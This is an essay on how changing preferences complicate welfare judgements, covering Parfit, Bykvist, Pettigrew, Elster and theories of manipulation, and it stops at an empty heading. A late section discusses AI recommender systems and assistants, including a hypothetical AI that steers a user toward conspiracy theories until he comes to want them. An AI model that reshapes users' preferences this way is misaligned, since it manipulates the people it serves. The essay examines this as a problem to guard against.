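Her λ is 0.4, and she gives each stage of her career half the weight of the one before. She starts out wholly ambitious. She would enjoy long hours more if she became more easygoing, but she will go part-time once her outlook is less than 22 percent ambitious. Bernheim and colleagues prove that the change can be gradual in cases like hers. By their formulas, she becomes 63 percent ambitious, then 22 percent, and then wholly easygoing, when she permanently gives up long hours.

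Judged by the preferences she starts with, these stages are worth 6.4, 6.9 and then 5.6 from there on, compared with 6 for staying as she is. She would most like to stop at 22 percent, but she knows that by then she will want to go further. She goes ahead anyway, because the first two stages make up for the last. At the start, then, she prefers the whole sequence to staying as she is, but not the outlook it ends with. Once she has that outlook, she will prefer it too, so whether she calls the change an improvement depends on when we ask and whether we mean the whole sequence or only the final outlook.

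Bernheim and colleagues also show that a long enough temporary ban on one activity can make a person adopt the other outlook permanently. A tax high enough to stop the activity can do the same. Suppose the Paul whose λ is 0.5, who would freely choose to remain an artist, discounts the future by 10 percent a year. If the government banned him from working as an artist for five years, he would adopt the banker's outlook at once rather than spend those years hating his job. When the ban ended, he would stay in banking and sincerely prefer his new outlook. His later approval would be no better as evidence than Ann's after someone forced her to switch to coffee, which is one reason to ask how a change in wants came about.

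People in the model may also choose to stay divided between worldviews. Bernheim and colleagues conjectured that people with low flexibility would end up with a pure worldview, but Liu disproves this with a counterexample. A woman might, for instance, be torn equally between a devout and a secular outlook. Occasional observance is worth 0 to her by either outlook, while a fully devout or fully secular life is worth 1 by its own outlook and −3 by the other. Either full life is therefore worth −1 by her present mixture, and converting to either outlook scores (1 − λ) − λ, or 1 − 2λ. If λ is above one half, that score is below the 0 she gets from occasional observance, so she will stay torn forever, although converting is free and she would value her life more highly afterwards.

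If we used the formula as a criterion of welfare, we would conclude that she is right to stay torn and that a more flexible woman with the same values is right to convert. That may fairly describe what each of them wants, but λ measures how much a person's present outlook counts in her choices, and the model gives no reason to think it should count for that much in deciding what is good for her. Nor can we just favour whatever leads people to value their lives more at the time. Liu shows that this value settles down along any path the model predicts, but adds that this result doesn't rank policies that give people different preferences.

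### Which cases this settles

A higher-order preference settles the matter most convincingly when the person holds it both before and after the change and it doesn't rest on ignorance. The smoker's preference meets both conditions, as does that of a man who has racist instincts and wishes he didn't, an example from *Recognising the importance of preference change*. Ann's course on Bartók probably qualifies too, if she knew roughly what she was taking on and is glad of it afterwards. In these cases the view does better than the both-tastes test, because the person has a standard that stays the same while their first-order wants change.

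Some economists want to collect evidence of higher-order preferences. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* argues that data on second-order preferences would add information about what people value and who they wish to become. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, proposes relying on "confirmed choices", those that people say, at the time of the evaluation, they would want themselves to repeat. A survey could find that most smokers would not confirm their choice to buy their last packet. For Paul, the result would depend on the date of the survey.

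Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that higher-order desires are only more desires, and that being about other desires gives them no special authority to overrule first-order ones. A woman who was raised to be ashamed of her ambition may want to be rid of it, for example, but the ambition may be the better guide. Frankfurt had said that a person can stop the series of ever-higher orders of desire by identifying decisively with one of her desires. That explains how she makes up her mind, but it does not settle whether the artist's desires or the banker's should count, because the banker identifies with his as decisively as the artist did. Knight met a similar difficulty when he found that we can criticise an end only by taking another end as given.

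For people like Paul, then, the view recreates the original problem one level up. Each of his extended rankings favours its own life, and a third-order preference need not be more stable than a second-order one. The problem also arises outside dramatic changes of career. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) argues that methods which work for small interventions, such as moving the fruit to the front of a cafeteria, don't carry over to large ones such as climate policy. A diner who takes an apple because it was nearer probably still has the same view of what sort of eater she would like to be, but a policy that changes what a whole country eats over a generation is likely to change such views as well.

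## Weighing a person's earlier and later preferences together

Paul's outlook as an artist and his outlook as a banker each favour their own life, and moving to higher-order preferences doesn't change that. Another response is to give each outlook some weight instead of looking for the one that should decide. A town council choosing between a stadium and a library weighs residents' wishes against one another without asking whose preferences are the true ones, and a person could do the same with what she wants at twenty, forty and seventy.

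### Ambitions a person has given up

If every stage of a life has a say, so do the stages that are over. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, tests this on himself. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he wanted above all to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. He did stop, though he never decided that poetry was less worthwhile than he had thought. Does he now have a reason to write poems? (Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, adapt the case to an AI assistant that could push him towards poetry.)

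Parfit's desire to be a poet was neither conditional on its own persistence nor lost because he changed his mind about what was worth wanting, which rules out two easy answers. Ann's desire on Friday to swim on Saturday is conditional in this way, because she wants to swim only if she still feels like it. If she doesn't, Friday's desire gives her no reason to swim. Someone who loses her faith and no longer wants to be a nun has changed her mind about what is worth wanting.

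The case for counting past desires starts from the widely accepted view that it is foolish to ignore what you will want later. The usual explanation is that the timing of a desire makes no difference to its importance. If so, past desires should count too, and Parfit has a strong reason to write the poems he once wanted to write, even though he no longer wants to. He expects most people to find this hard to believe, which is the case against counting past desires. But anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say that timing does matter, and then needs a new explanation of why future desires should count in full when past ones count for nothing.

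Parfit thinks desires that rest on ideals raise a different difficulty. Suppose a twenty-year-old socialist expects to be a conservative at sixty. Modesty about her present ideals might lead her to give the later ones equal weight. But other people are as likely to be right as her older self, so the same modesty would apply to their ideals. Parfit concludes that she can't defend counting all the ideals of her own life equally while ignoring everyone else's.

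Pettigrew suggests in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that the present self makes decisions on behalf of the whole person, and so has to consider that person's other selves in particular. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), he adds that when the present self benefits from a past self's sacrifice, it may owe that past self's desires significant weight. One of his characters, Blandine, wanted for years to be a musician and now wants to study physics. Suppose she would pay for her degree with money she earned working nights and had saved to record an album. It is plausible that she owes her younger self something, but this may be like what she would owe a generous aunt. It could be a reason to record the album without making the album better for her than the degree.

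### Letting each self judge only its own life

In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Krister Bykvist (2006) goes to the other extreme and counts only how a person feels about a life while she is leading it. He considers someone who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single, the same anti-adaptive pattern as the city dweller who longs for the country. He concludes that how she would have felt about a life she never leads is irrelevant. He notes that Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) seems to suggest a similar principle.

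Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, works this out with numbers. A positive number means that she likes a life, a negative number that she dislikes it, and zero that she is indifferent. In one of his examples, she feels as follows:

| | About life A | About life B |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads A | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads B | 8 | 6 |

She prefers A whichever life she leads, so the both-tastes test favours A. But Bykvist compares how she would feel about A while living it (indifferent, 0) with how she would feel about B while living it (positive, 6), and concludes that B is better for her. The 8 doesn't count in A's favour, because she would like A that much only if she weren't living it.

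This is a serious challenge to the both-tastes test, which looked like the safest rule available. Bykvist also shows that the test can rank three lives in a cycle. His example has the same structure as von Weizsäcker's three bundles, where the test ranks B above A, C above B and A above C.

A defender of the test might say that the woman who chooses B will regret missing A. Bykvist replies that the 6 measures how she feels about her life as a whole, including any regret, so the number would be lower if regret spoiled the life for her. His conclusion seems right if the numbers mean what he says, but a ranking of A above B has no zero point, so he has to add information about whether she likes each life, which a strict preference-satisfaction view leaves out.

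In some cases, he needs only a zero point that separates liking a life from disliking it. In his numbers for the marriage case, the woman would dislike her life if she married (−2) and like it if she stayed single (6), so she should stay single. If she would like both lives, he also has to compare how much each possible self would like her own life. He thinks we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath.

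For simplicity, Bykvist assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life. He therefore leaves open what to do about someone like Paul, who spends years as an artist before his tastes change and he becomes a banker. Judging Paul's life as a banker only by his attitudes at that time would ignore ideals that he holds now and means to apply to his future. Bykvist, for example, wants to be honest in the future even if he has become dishonest by then. His conclusion covers only lives that are equally worthwhile by some objective standard, so it doesn't imply that a contented liar has done well.

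### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew gives the earlier self a vote as well. He calls the value a person places on a whole life at a given time her local utility at that time. When she makes a decision, she should use her global utility, which for each possible life is

(weight of self 1 × its local utility) + (weight of self 2 × its local utility) + …,

with one term for each of her selves in that life and weights that add up to 1.

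Another of his characters, Aneri, has to choose between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police. She values conforming only slightly more than making her own decisions, so the police, where she would make very few, would frustrate her as she is now. But she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. With invented numbers, her choice might look like this:

| | Conservation | Police |
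|---|---|---|
| Value to Aneri now | 10 | 4 |
| Value to the Aneri who has done that job | 8 | 9 |
| Global utility with equal weights | 9 | 6.5 |

With equal weights, she should choose conservation. If only the later selves counted, she should join the police, which gets 9 against 8 for conservation. The police has the higher weighted sum only if the later self gets more than six-sevenths of the weight.

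If we double the scale of the Aneri who has joined the police, her 9 becomes 18. She ranks everything as before and would make all the same choices, but joining the police now scores higher, by 11 to 9. As with Broome's comfort and excitement, nothing in her preferences determines which scale is right. Pettigrew can't avoid this problem by using rankings alone. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, and Pettigrew avoids that result partly by assuming that the sizes of utilities mean something.

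We could try to put both selves on a common scale by using something they presumably mind equally, such as a week of toothache. If avoiding it is worth 2 units to Aneri now and 1 unit to her later self in the police, we should double the later self's numbers. This is better than setting every self's scale to run from 0 to 1, but it assumes that police training hasn't changed how much she minds pain.

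The result also depends on how we count selves. The table treats Aneri as two people, one before the choice and one after. Pettigrew's theory gives her a local utility at every point in her life, so we could instead count years. Suppose she chooses at 25, lives to 85, and has had her present values since she was 18. She then holds her present values for seven years and her later ones for sixty. If each year gets equal weight, joining the police scores higher, by about 8.5 to 8.2, even though the numbers in the table are the same.

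### Why some selves get more weight

Pettigrew doesn't think there is one correct set of weights. He thinks a person should normally give all her selves some weight, because she is choosing for all of them. She should give more to selves that her decision affects disproportionately and to those that made sacrifices for her. She may give none to a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent. A vegetarian, for instance, can ignore how much she used to value eating meat.

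Beyond these obligations, she may give more weight to the selves she identifies with, as people favour their families, or weight all her selves as equally as possible. So two women with Aneri's prospects could choose different careers without either making a mistake.

This freedom is reasonable in a theory of how to decide, but it makes it hard to judge whether joining the police made Aneri better off. At 25, she might give her later self a quarter of the weight and favour conservation, but at 50 she might give that self nine-tenths and favour the police. Pettigrew replies that someone choosing for a group doesn't have to use the weights that its other members would have chosen. Aneri can therefore use the weights she holds when she decides, but an economist judging the result still has to choose between her weights at 25 and her weights at 50. Voorhoeve raised the same problem about extended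 preferences, although it arises less often here because the two sets of weights may well lead to the same answer.

### Choices that nobody can value in advance

Aneri at least knows roughly what the two jobs involve. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that in some choices a person can't know even that much about her options. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she couldn't have learned without it and also changes what she cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example.

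In a talk, *The Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul imagines a single chance to become a vampire. The friends and relatives who have already done it all say it is wonderful. But they say so as vampires, and a human can't know what being one is like. She thinks having a child is a similar choice. According to *Transformative Decision* (2018), she argues that what being a parent is like is central to the decision to have a child, and that imagination, testimony and science can't reveal it in advance.

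This is less damaging to the weighted sum than it may appear. To fill in the table, Aneri needs to know how much her later self would value life in the police, which isn't the same as knowing what that life is like. Other people can give her evidence of how much she would value it. If seven in ten officers like her would put it at 9 and the rest at 2, she can use the average, 6.9. Pettigrew does something similar when he says he has spoken to enough parents to know that his preferences would probably reverse if he adopted a child.

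But she would need to find officers who used to be like her, and a way to measure their enthusiasm on the same scale as hers. The vampire example illustrates the measurement problem. Even if all the vampires call their lives the best thing ever, a human can't tell whether they value those lives more than she values hers, or only more than they would now value being human.

### Judging policies by people's own lights

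Policymakers face this problem when they steer people towards choices that will change their preferences. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended "nudges", such as listing the healthy dishes first on a menu, which influence choices without removing options or making them much more costly. They proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people nudged would afterwards consider themselves better off, assuming they were well informed and reasoning well.

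In a 2019 paper, L. A. Paul and Sunstein pointed out a problem with the test. Pettigrew illustrates the problem with a man who slightly prefers to remain childless. The government nudges him to adopt, and he loves the child so much that he is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, but only because it changed the values by which he judges it. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein call the test indeterminate for such choices, because people might be happy either way. They think looking at welfare directly might settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether the options are comparable.

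It might seem enough to ask people both before and after the nudge. Pettigrew thinks this fails too. Here are his numbers for the man who comes to love parenthood and for another who doesn't:

| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

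(Both keep their original values if they don't adopt.)

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, but adopting makes him value his life far less. The both-tastes test favours the life he would hardly value, as it does in Bykvist's example. Pettigrew therefore asks people for their global utilities at both times, and counts a nudge as legitimate only if those utilities favour it at both times. If the present self gets three times the weight of the later one, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 for the unhappy parent, less than the 120 for staying childless, so the government shouldn't nudge him to adopt.

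The weighted sum also explains why expecting to be glad of a choice can be a poor reason to make it. Pettigrew adapts a case from Elizabeth Harman in which Deborah can conceive now, while she has a virus that would probably give her child cancer at around forty, or wait three months and have a healthy child. If she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait. But if she waits, she will presumably love the other child just as much. Her later self would be about equally happy with either choice, so her present preference for waiting decides between them.

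### Producing an enthusiastic later self

For the happy parent, adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 with the same weights, against 12 for staying childless. He will also be glad of it afterwards. Pettigrew's test therefore allows the government to nudge him to adopt, the same nudge that seemed wrong in the first place. Both the original test and Pettigrew's allow it because the later self approves, but Pettigrew's also takes into account how strongly he approves. Here he approves so strongly that his later self would outvote his present one with just over a thirtieth of the weight.

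Counting later preferences gives a lot of power to anyone who can produce enthusiasm. Suppose the police academy learns to make recruits adore the job. With equal weights, it only needs to raise the later Aneri's score from 9 to just above 14 for joining the police to become the better choice. It doesn't have to improve the work or persuade the present Aneri of anything. If we count years equally, the academy also gains by recruiting people young, because someone who comes to love the job at 18 will have more years of that preference to count than someone who does so at 50.

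Pettigrew could reply that Aneri may give little weight to a self she finds alien, and none to one whose values she finds abhorrent. This protects her from becoming a contented torturer, but it protects her less from acquiring harmless enthusiasms. A manipulator can overcome any positive weight, however small, by making the later self value her life more strongly, unless there is a limit to how strongly anyone can value a life. Setting such a limit would again require a common scale.

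He can also insist that the person herself sets the weights, not whoever wants to influence her. A nudger has to find out what her weights are, or have strong evidence of how she would set them, which he admits is hard. If Aneri gives her later selves real weight, she has in a sense agreed to take their happiness into account, but she hasn't agreed to let someone else create a new self for her. Similarly, a mother can promise to treat all her future children equally without letting her neighbours decide how many she will have.

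Pettigrew's strongest reply concerns people who have not set their weights and might have set them against the change if asked. He says the government may not nudge them into parenthood even if they would later endorse it, because a government that shapes its citizens' ends abuses its power, as it would by putting party propaganda in schools. This seems right, but the reason doesn't come from the weighted sum, and it is hard to see why it should stop applying once people have set their weights, since the happy parent's government is also shaping his ends. Pettigrew tentatively extends the objection to anyone with very significant power over a person's life. That might cover the police academy once Aneri has enrolled, but hardly a small firm that turns casual joggers into devotees of its running shoes.

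## Judging a change of wants by how it came about

Pettigrew objects to a government that nudges people into parenthood because of what it does to them, and the objection stands even if all of them end up delighted. Some philosophers build a standard on such objections. On their view, we have to know how a person came to have a new want before we can tell whether it deserves to count. Knowing what she wants, or how firmly she approves of wanting it, isn't enough. Suppose two men are content to stay for good in the village where they were born. One has travelled and chosen to come home, and the other gave up the idea of leaving after his landlord forbade it. They want the same thing, but we might respect the first man's contentment and discount the second's.

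The preference-satisfaction view cannot account for this distinction. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a preference as satisfied if and only if the thing preferred is the case. Both men prefer to stay and do stay, so both preferences are satisfied.

### Sour grapes and character planning

The second man resembles the fox in Elster's *Sour Grapes*, who thinks the grapes are sour only because he was convinced that he would never get them. Someone who counts only wants would say that the fox loses nothing if others keep the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them, but Elster concludes that nobody can use the fox's opinion to justify doing so. In the same way, the landlord can't defend his ban by pointing out that the villager is happy to stay.

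Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, says that whether a preference is autonomous depends on what shaped it, not on its content. He admits that he can't define autonomy, but compares it to good judgement about facts, which some people clearly have more of than others. He says that wants lack autonomy if, for example, they come from adjusting to what is possible or hankering after what isn't, copying other people or making a point of differing from them, or an unreasonable attachment to the old or the new.

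People can also adjust to their limits deliberately. A Stoic who can't reach the grapes might train herself to stop wanting them, without pretending that they are sour. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it is compatible with autonomy. He cites the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's remark that the fox's words would be good Buddhism if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes. Learning differs from both character planning and self-deception, because a fox who eats a grape and finds it sour has good evidence for his opinion.

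In von Weizsäcker's sense of "adaptive", people come to favour what they have, whereas the fox's opinion depends on what he can get. Mongin (1991) points out that Elster sometimes treats the two as the same. One of Elster's examples is a man who wants to be in Paris when he is in London, and in London when he is in Paris. He can leave either city whenever he likes, so his options never change, and only his location affects what he wants.

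### Working through a case

Suppose a nurse called Rosa wants to run her ward, but her hospital promotes only nurses with a degree and she doesn't have one. Two years later, she says she would hate the job. Elster's discussion suggests several ways to check whether this is sour grapes.

We could test a change of wants by seeing whether it reverses when the option returns. If the hospital drops its rule and Rosa applies the same week, her dislike of the job probably came from not being able to have it. If she had learned something about the job, say by standing in for the manager one summer and spending it on staff rotas, dropping the rule wouldn't change her mind. But habits can be as hard to reverse as learning, and Mongin notes that the two look alike from outside. Elster's example is a farmer who has worked in the city and comes home full of nostalgia for the country. He may know both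 lives and prefer the country, or he may be hooked on the life he grew up with. Nor would Rosa's applying prove she had been fooling herself, since a sensible Stoic would also set aside an ambition while it was hopeless and take it up again when it wasn't.

Elster also expects unplanned adaptation to overshoot. Rosa might come to despise managers so much that she refuses even to supervise students, though the hospital would let her and she would once have enjoyed it. If she had planned the change in her character, she would have given up only the wants she couldn't satisfy. Mongin says that this prediction hasn't been tested, and that a test is hard to design because people can plan their character and adapt without noticing at the same time. A soldier who asks to go to the front removes his chance to run away, and he may also hope that battle will make him brave. If he becomes callous, we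 can't tell whether he planned badly or adapted without noticing.

Another sign is which option Rosa has changed her mind about. Elster says that people who adapt tend to think less of what they can't have, while people who plan their characters tend to think more of what they can have. But if all we know is that Rosa used to rank managing above nursing and now ranks it below, her opinion of either job could have changed. As Mongin says, ordinary utility theory has no absolute zero to measure from. Bykvist had to add one before he could say whether someone liked her life. We would have to ask Rosa whether she enjoys nursing more than she used to, and rely on her memory.

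It also matters whether she still wants something out of reach. If Rosa wants to run the ward jointly with another nurse, which no hospital in the country allows, she hasn't simply trimmed her wants to fit her options. Elster would take this as a reason to presume that her wants are autonomous.

These signs can conflict. Elster considers people who preferred village life to factory life before the Industrial Revolution and factory life to village life after it. By then, they would have liked a fairer industrial society even more. He sees the change as a step towards autonomy because they want something they can't have. But he also tentatively suggests that a change in a person's options should never reverse autonomous preferences, and these people's preferences did reverse. Mongin adds that this condition requires the villagers to have ranked an industrial society before anyone had seen one.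 It seems better to drop the condition, since it would also count against anyone who tried the city once the roads opened and found that she liked it.

### Contentment among people with few options

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum helped develop the capability approach, which judges lives by what people are able to do and be. According to *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (2009), they and Elster criticised utilitarianism because people adapt to bad circumstances, so deprivation is likely to distort what they say about their well-being. Sen used a survey from 1944, the year after the great famine in Bengal. Nearly half the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3 percent of widows did, although widows were an especially deprived group.

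Elster's fox is a poor model for many of these cases. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster had in mind an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something unattainable. The fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them. A widow who grew up expecting little may never have had a larger ambition, so she would have no earlier want to return to if her options improved. We can still doubt that her contentment shows she has enough, but only because we think someone in her position would want more if she had known anything better. That is a claim about her circumstances as well as about how her wants arose.

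Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many wants others have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. For example, a pianist who injures her hand might come to love conducting. She probably wouldn't have tried it if she could still play, but spending forty years longing for the piano wouldn't be more rational. Bruckner distinguishes good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person would endorse them on reflection. The pianist's want passes this test, but the widow's might too, because the same deprivation may have shaped both the widow's wants and the standards she uses to judge them.

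*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* traces the fault in some of these wants to an error in reasoning, in which people change the meaning of their own reasons. The pianist doesn't do this, but a man who has always wanted interesting work and can't find any, for example, might start calling his job interesting because the hours are regular.

*Disability, rationality, and justice* distinguishes adaptive preferences that are unreliable guides to a person's well-being from those that are unreliable guides to what justice requires, and counts only the first kind as irrational. Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair has built a life he loves around the few buildings in his town that he can enter. His contentment may be excellent evidence that his life is going well, but the council can't cite it as a reason not to build ramps. The distinction settles much of the disagreement, because Bruckner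 can be right about the man's rationality and Elster about what the council owes him.

It is still often hard to know whether a want is adaptive. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* draws on a project about young people who had rejected higher education. A seventeen-year-old who would rather repair motorcycles than go to university may have ruled out university because nobody he knows went, or he may just like motorcycles. An adviser who attributed every such refusal to deprivation could dismiss his reasons without hearing them.

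### What makes an influence manipulative

Nobody set out to change the fox's mind, but people do sometimes try to change what others want, and philosophers disagree about what makes such influence manipulative. Some say that a manipulator bypasses the other person's reasoning. Others say that he tricks her. In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle developed a broad version of this second view, in which the trick can be to give her a false belief, or a feeling or desire that the manipulator himself considers out of place. A third view is that he pressures her without forcing her, for example by nagging her or making her feel guilty.

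Here is how these accounts apply to four ways in which a woman's wants might change:

| | Bypasses her reasoning? | Tricks her? | Puts pressure on her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At school, she has to recite poems until she loves them | Partly | No | Yes |
| A perfume advertisement makes her associate the bottle with mountains | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| A therapist cures her fear of dogs by gradual exposure | Largely | No | A little |
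| She falls in love with a colleague | Largely | Not if he is honest | No |

If bypassing reason discredits a want, then her love for her colleague is as suspect as her wish for the perfume. Her love also arose without her reasoning, so by this test it is no more entitled to count, even if nobody is manipulating her.

On the pressure account, the school's influence is the most objectionable, which seems wrong unless the pressure is severe. Trickery better explains what is wrong with the firm that teaches a pupil to fear that she smells, since the firm probably knows that her fear is exaggerated. But a sect leader who sincerely believes his doctrine isn't tricking anyone in Noggle's sense, however much damage he does.

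Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, offers a narrower version of the bypassing account. He reaches it by asking how the fox differs from the Stoic. Elster describes the difference in several ways. He calls the fox's change "purely causal", but the Stoic's training has causes too. He also calls it unconscious, but most wants arise unconsciously, including the desire for dinner or sleep.

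Elster also suggests that drives shape the fox's wants, whereas higher-order preferences shape the Stoic's. Colburn replies that a higher-order preference can itself be a case of sour grapes. In an example he takes from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a woman wants to have only obedient desires, so she unconsciously suppresses her reluctance to wash her husband's dishes. She may want to have only obedient desires just because her society offers so little to independent women.

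Colburn thinks the real problem is covert influence, which explains a person's want only as long as she doesn't know about it. Suppose a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. People in the audience come to want ice cream and think they want it because it is delicious. If one of them finds out about the pictures, she will either disown the want or find reasons of her own for keeping it. Either way, the pictures would no longer explain why she sincerely wants ice cream. The influence on the fox is covert in the same way, because he couldn't go on believing the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because they were out of reach.

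This gives better results for the four cases. The patient can understand exactly how exposure therapy works and still lose her fear of dogs. The pupil can know that she loves the poems because she had to repeat them. The woman can know that she fell in love with her colleague because they happened to share an office during a hard winter, and still love him.

Advertising is a less clear case. Colburn borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which people buy cosmetics because the advertisements appeal to an unconscious desire for adventure. A slogan that openly told customers to buy the brand if they had a sense of adventure would sound silly. But people who know all about branding, including those who work in it, still buy the brands, and an influence that still works when people know about it isn't covert. Colburn says only that covert influence undermines independence, not that wants are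 independent whenever it is absent, so he could object to these advertisements on other grounds, but he would need to explain what they are.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with wants formed in this way. Suppose a man takes up running because he unconsciously envies his brother, and would be too embarrassed to continue if he realised it. He is fit, he loves running, and he thinks he does it for the fresh air. Colburn can say that the man hasn't decided for himself what is valuable, but even if this is true, it doesn't follow that he would be better off if he didn't want to run.

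### Where writers on AI draw the line

*Recognising the importance of preference change*, by Matija Franklin and three colleagues, distinguishes between preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation, and applies the distinction to AI systems such as those that recommend songs or videos. They accept learning and character planning as ways for preferences to change, but reject manipulation and induced addiction. They also think people have "preference-change preferences", which are preferences about how their preferences form. For example, someone might be happy for friends to influence her taste in films but not want a company to do it.

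This allows the line between acceptable influence and manipulation to differ from person to person. One woman may want an app to nag her into running, while another would consider the same messages manipulative. But people's preferences about how they are influenced can change too. A sect leader's followers may sincerely want him alone to shape their preferences, and a system good at changing people's tastes might also be good at making them comfortable with its methods.

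The paper also describes a proposal under which anyone trying to influence people should help them reach their goals without changing those goals. This would rule out much advertising, but also teaching that gives a pupil a love of chemistry.

Franklin and his colleagues quote a draft of the European Union's AI Act, which would have banned subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour in harmful ways. The Act as passed also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but it still concerns distorted behaviour. A system could, over a year, give someone a taste for gossip videos without distorting any particular decision, because each time she would be choosing what she wanted at that moment.

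Nora Ammann (2024) asks what makes a change of values legitimate. She points out that AI systems could do harm either by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones. A music service that played Ann only the songs she already liked would avoid manipulating her, but she might never come to like Bartók.

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) turned part of this line of thought into a test for chatbots. In their simulated conversations, a user has an odd value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and must decide whether to act on it when that would mean giving up money or some other ordinary benefit. An assistant scores well if it accepts her value and helps her follow it, and badly if it steers her towards that benefit. They chose odd but harmless values so that moral objections or safety filters wouldn't affect the results.

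This is a good test of whether an assistant respects people's existing wants. It is less useful for telling legitimate changes in what people want from illegitimate ones, because a friend who gave the user honest reasons to care less about palindromes would also be steering her. Sturgeon and colleagues present their scores as a diagnostic, not as an objective measure of human agency.

Preferences alone may not be enough to distinguish desirable influence from undesirable influence. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them now, but if he became a conspiracy theorist he would always want to. Most people would side with Bob as he is now. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same pattern of preferences could fit a case where the influence seems desirable, such as a system showing him poems that bore him until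 he has read enough of them to love them.

Anyone who sees a difference between these stories must be relying on something besides Bob's two sets of preferences. It might be how the preferences changed, since the conspiracy theories deceive him and the poems don't. But it might also be that poetry is worth loving and conspiracy theories aren't worth believing. In that case, we would be judging the content of what Bob acquires, which this view was meant to avoid.

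### First tastes

People don't consent to their first tastes. Ann learned to like tea from her grandmother when she was too young to think about it, and she acquired her manners and many of her ideals in the same way. If a want counted only when the person had controlled how she acquired it, no want would count. She could only have controlled the process by acting on wants she already had, and these go back to childhood wants that she acquired without such control.

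Colburn can answer that he doesn't require control, or even that people form their wants consciously. He requires only that a person can look at the explanation for a want and still keep it. Ann can do this with her taste for tea, and most ordinary childhood influences pass the test. This seems right, but it sets a low standard. A child whose parents raise her to believe that girls shouldn't study may know who taught her this and think that they were right.

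One could add that a good upbringing gives children the means to revise what it taught them. A school can do this and still favor some tastes over others. The philosopher Zwarthoed argues that education for autonomy is compatible with forming cheap preferences, meaning tastes that people can satisfy with few resources. A school might teach its pupils to enjoy walking more than driving, and also teach them to question whether it should have done so. The landlord never gave the villager that chance. But the ability to question one's upbringing comes in degrees and is itself a product of upbringing, so a person's history will rarely show that a want is entirely her own or not her own at all.

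### Bad wants with clean histories

Elster separates autonomy, which depends on how a want arose, from morality, which depends on its content. He sees no way to rule out autonomous spite. A man could think carefully about his neighbour, free of envy and outside pressure, and conclude that he wants to see him ruined. Conversely, Elster says conformity can give people admirable wants. A woman may be honest only because everyone around her is.

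Elster discusses another such case in politics. A councillor who wants a new road past his own shop can't give that as his reason in a public debate, so he talks about the good of the town. Elster thinks that people who do this for long enough tend to come to care about the common good. He would like to explain this by the power of reason, because people who speak in its terms also expose themselves to it. But the councillor may only be bringing his wants into line with his speeches to relieve the discomfort of saying what he doesn't mean. That would still make him a better councillor for the town, but Elster concedes that his new concern wouldn't be autonomous.

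A defender can reply that how a want arose determines who may appeal to it. The landlord can't use the villager's contentment to justify the ban, and the uncle who drugged Paul can't use Paul's later happiness to excuse the drug. Both claims are sound, and neither depends on the new want being bad. But whether the person is better off is a separate question. A smoker who quits because of a health scare that a journalist invented was tricked into wanting to quit, but he is still better off for quitting.

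Even when a want deserves to be discounted, we need something to put in its place. For the fox, we can use the preference he had before he gave up. The widow has no such earlier preference, so we would have to guess what she would have wanted in a different life. In Voorhoeve's version of Paul's case, nobody tampered with Paul's tastes, so we have no reason to discount either set.

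## Standards of welfare that do not rest on satisfied preferences

If we discount the contentment of a widow who never had the chance to want more, we could still judge how well she is living by whether she has enough to eat and whether she can see a doctor, own land or remarry. These facts don't depend on what she has learned to expect, and we don't have to guess what she would have wanted in a different life. Some economists and philosophers conclude that if circumstances or other people can change what we want, we should measure welfare by something that doesn't change with our wants.

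Cowen (1993), in *The Scope and Limits of Preference Sovereignty*, calls economists' usual reliance on satisfied preferences "preference sovereignty" and notes that it defines gains from trade "relative to fixed ordinal preferences". That works when Ann swaps a jar of honey for her neighbour's jam, because both keep the rankings that made the swap attractive. But if a new school changes what half the town wants, the gain could be calculated from their old rankings or their new ones. This problem limits both the Pareto principle and cost-benefit analysis.

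### What people are able to do and be

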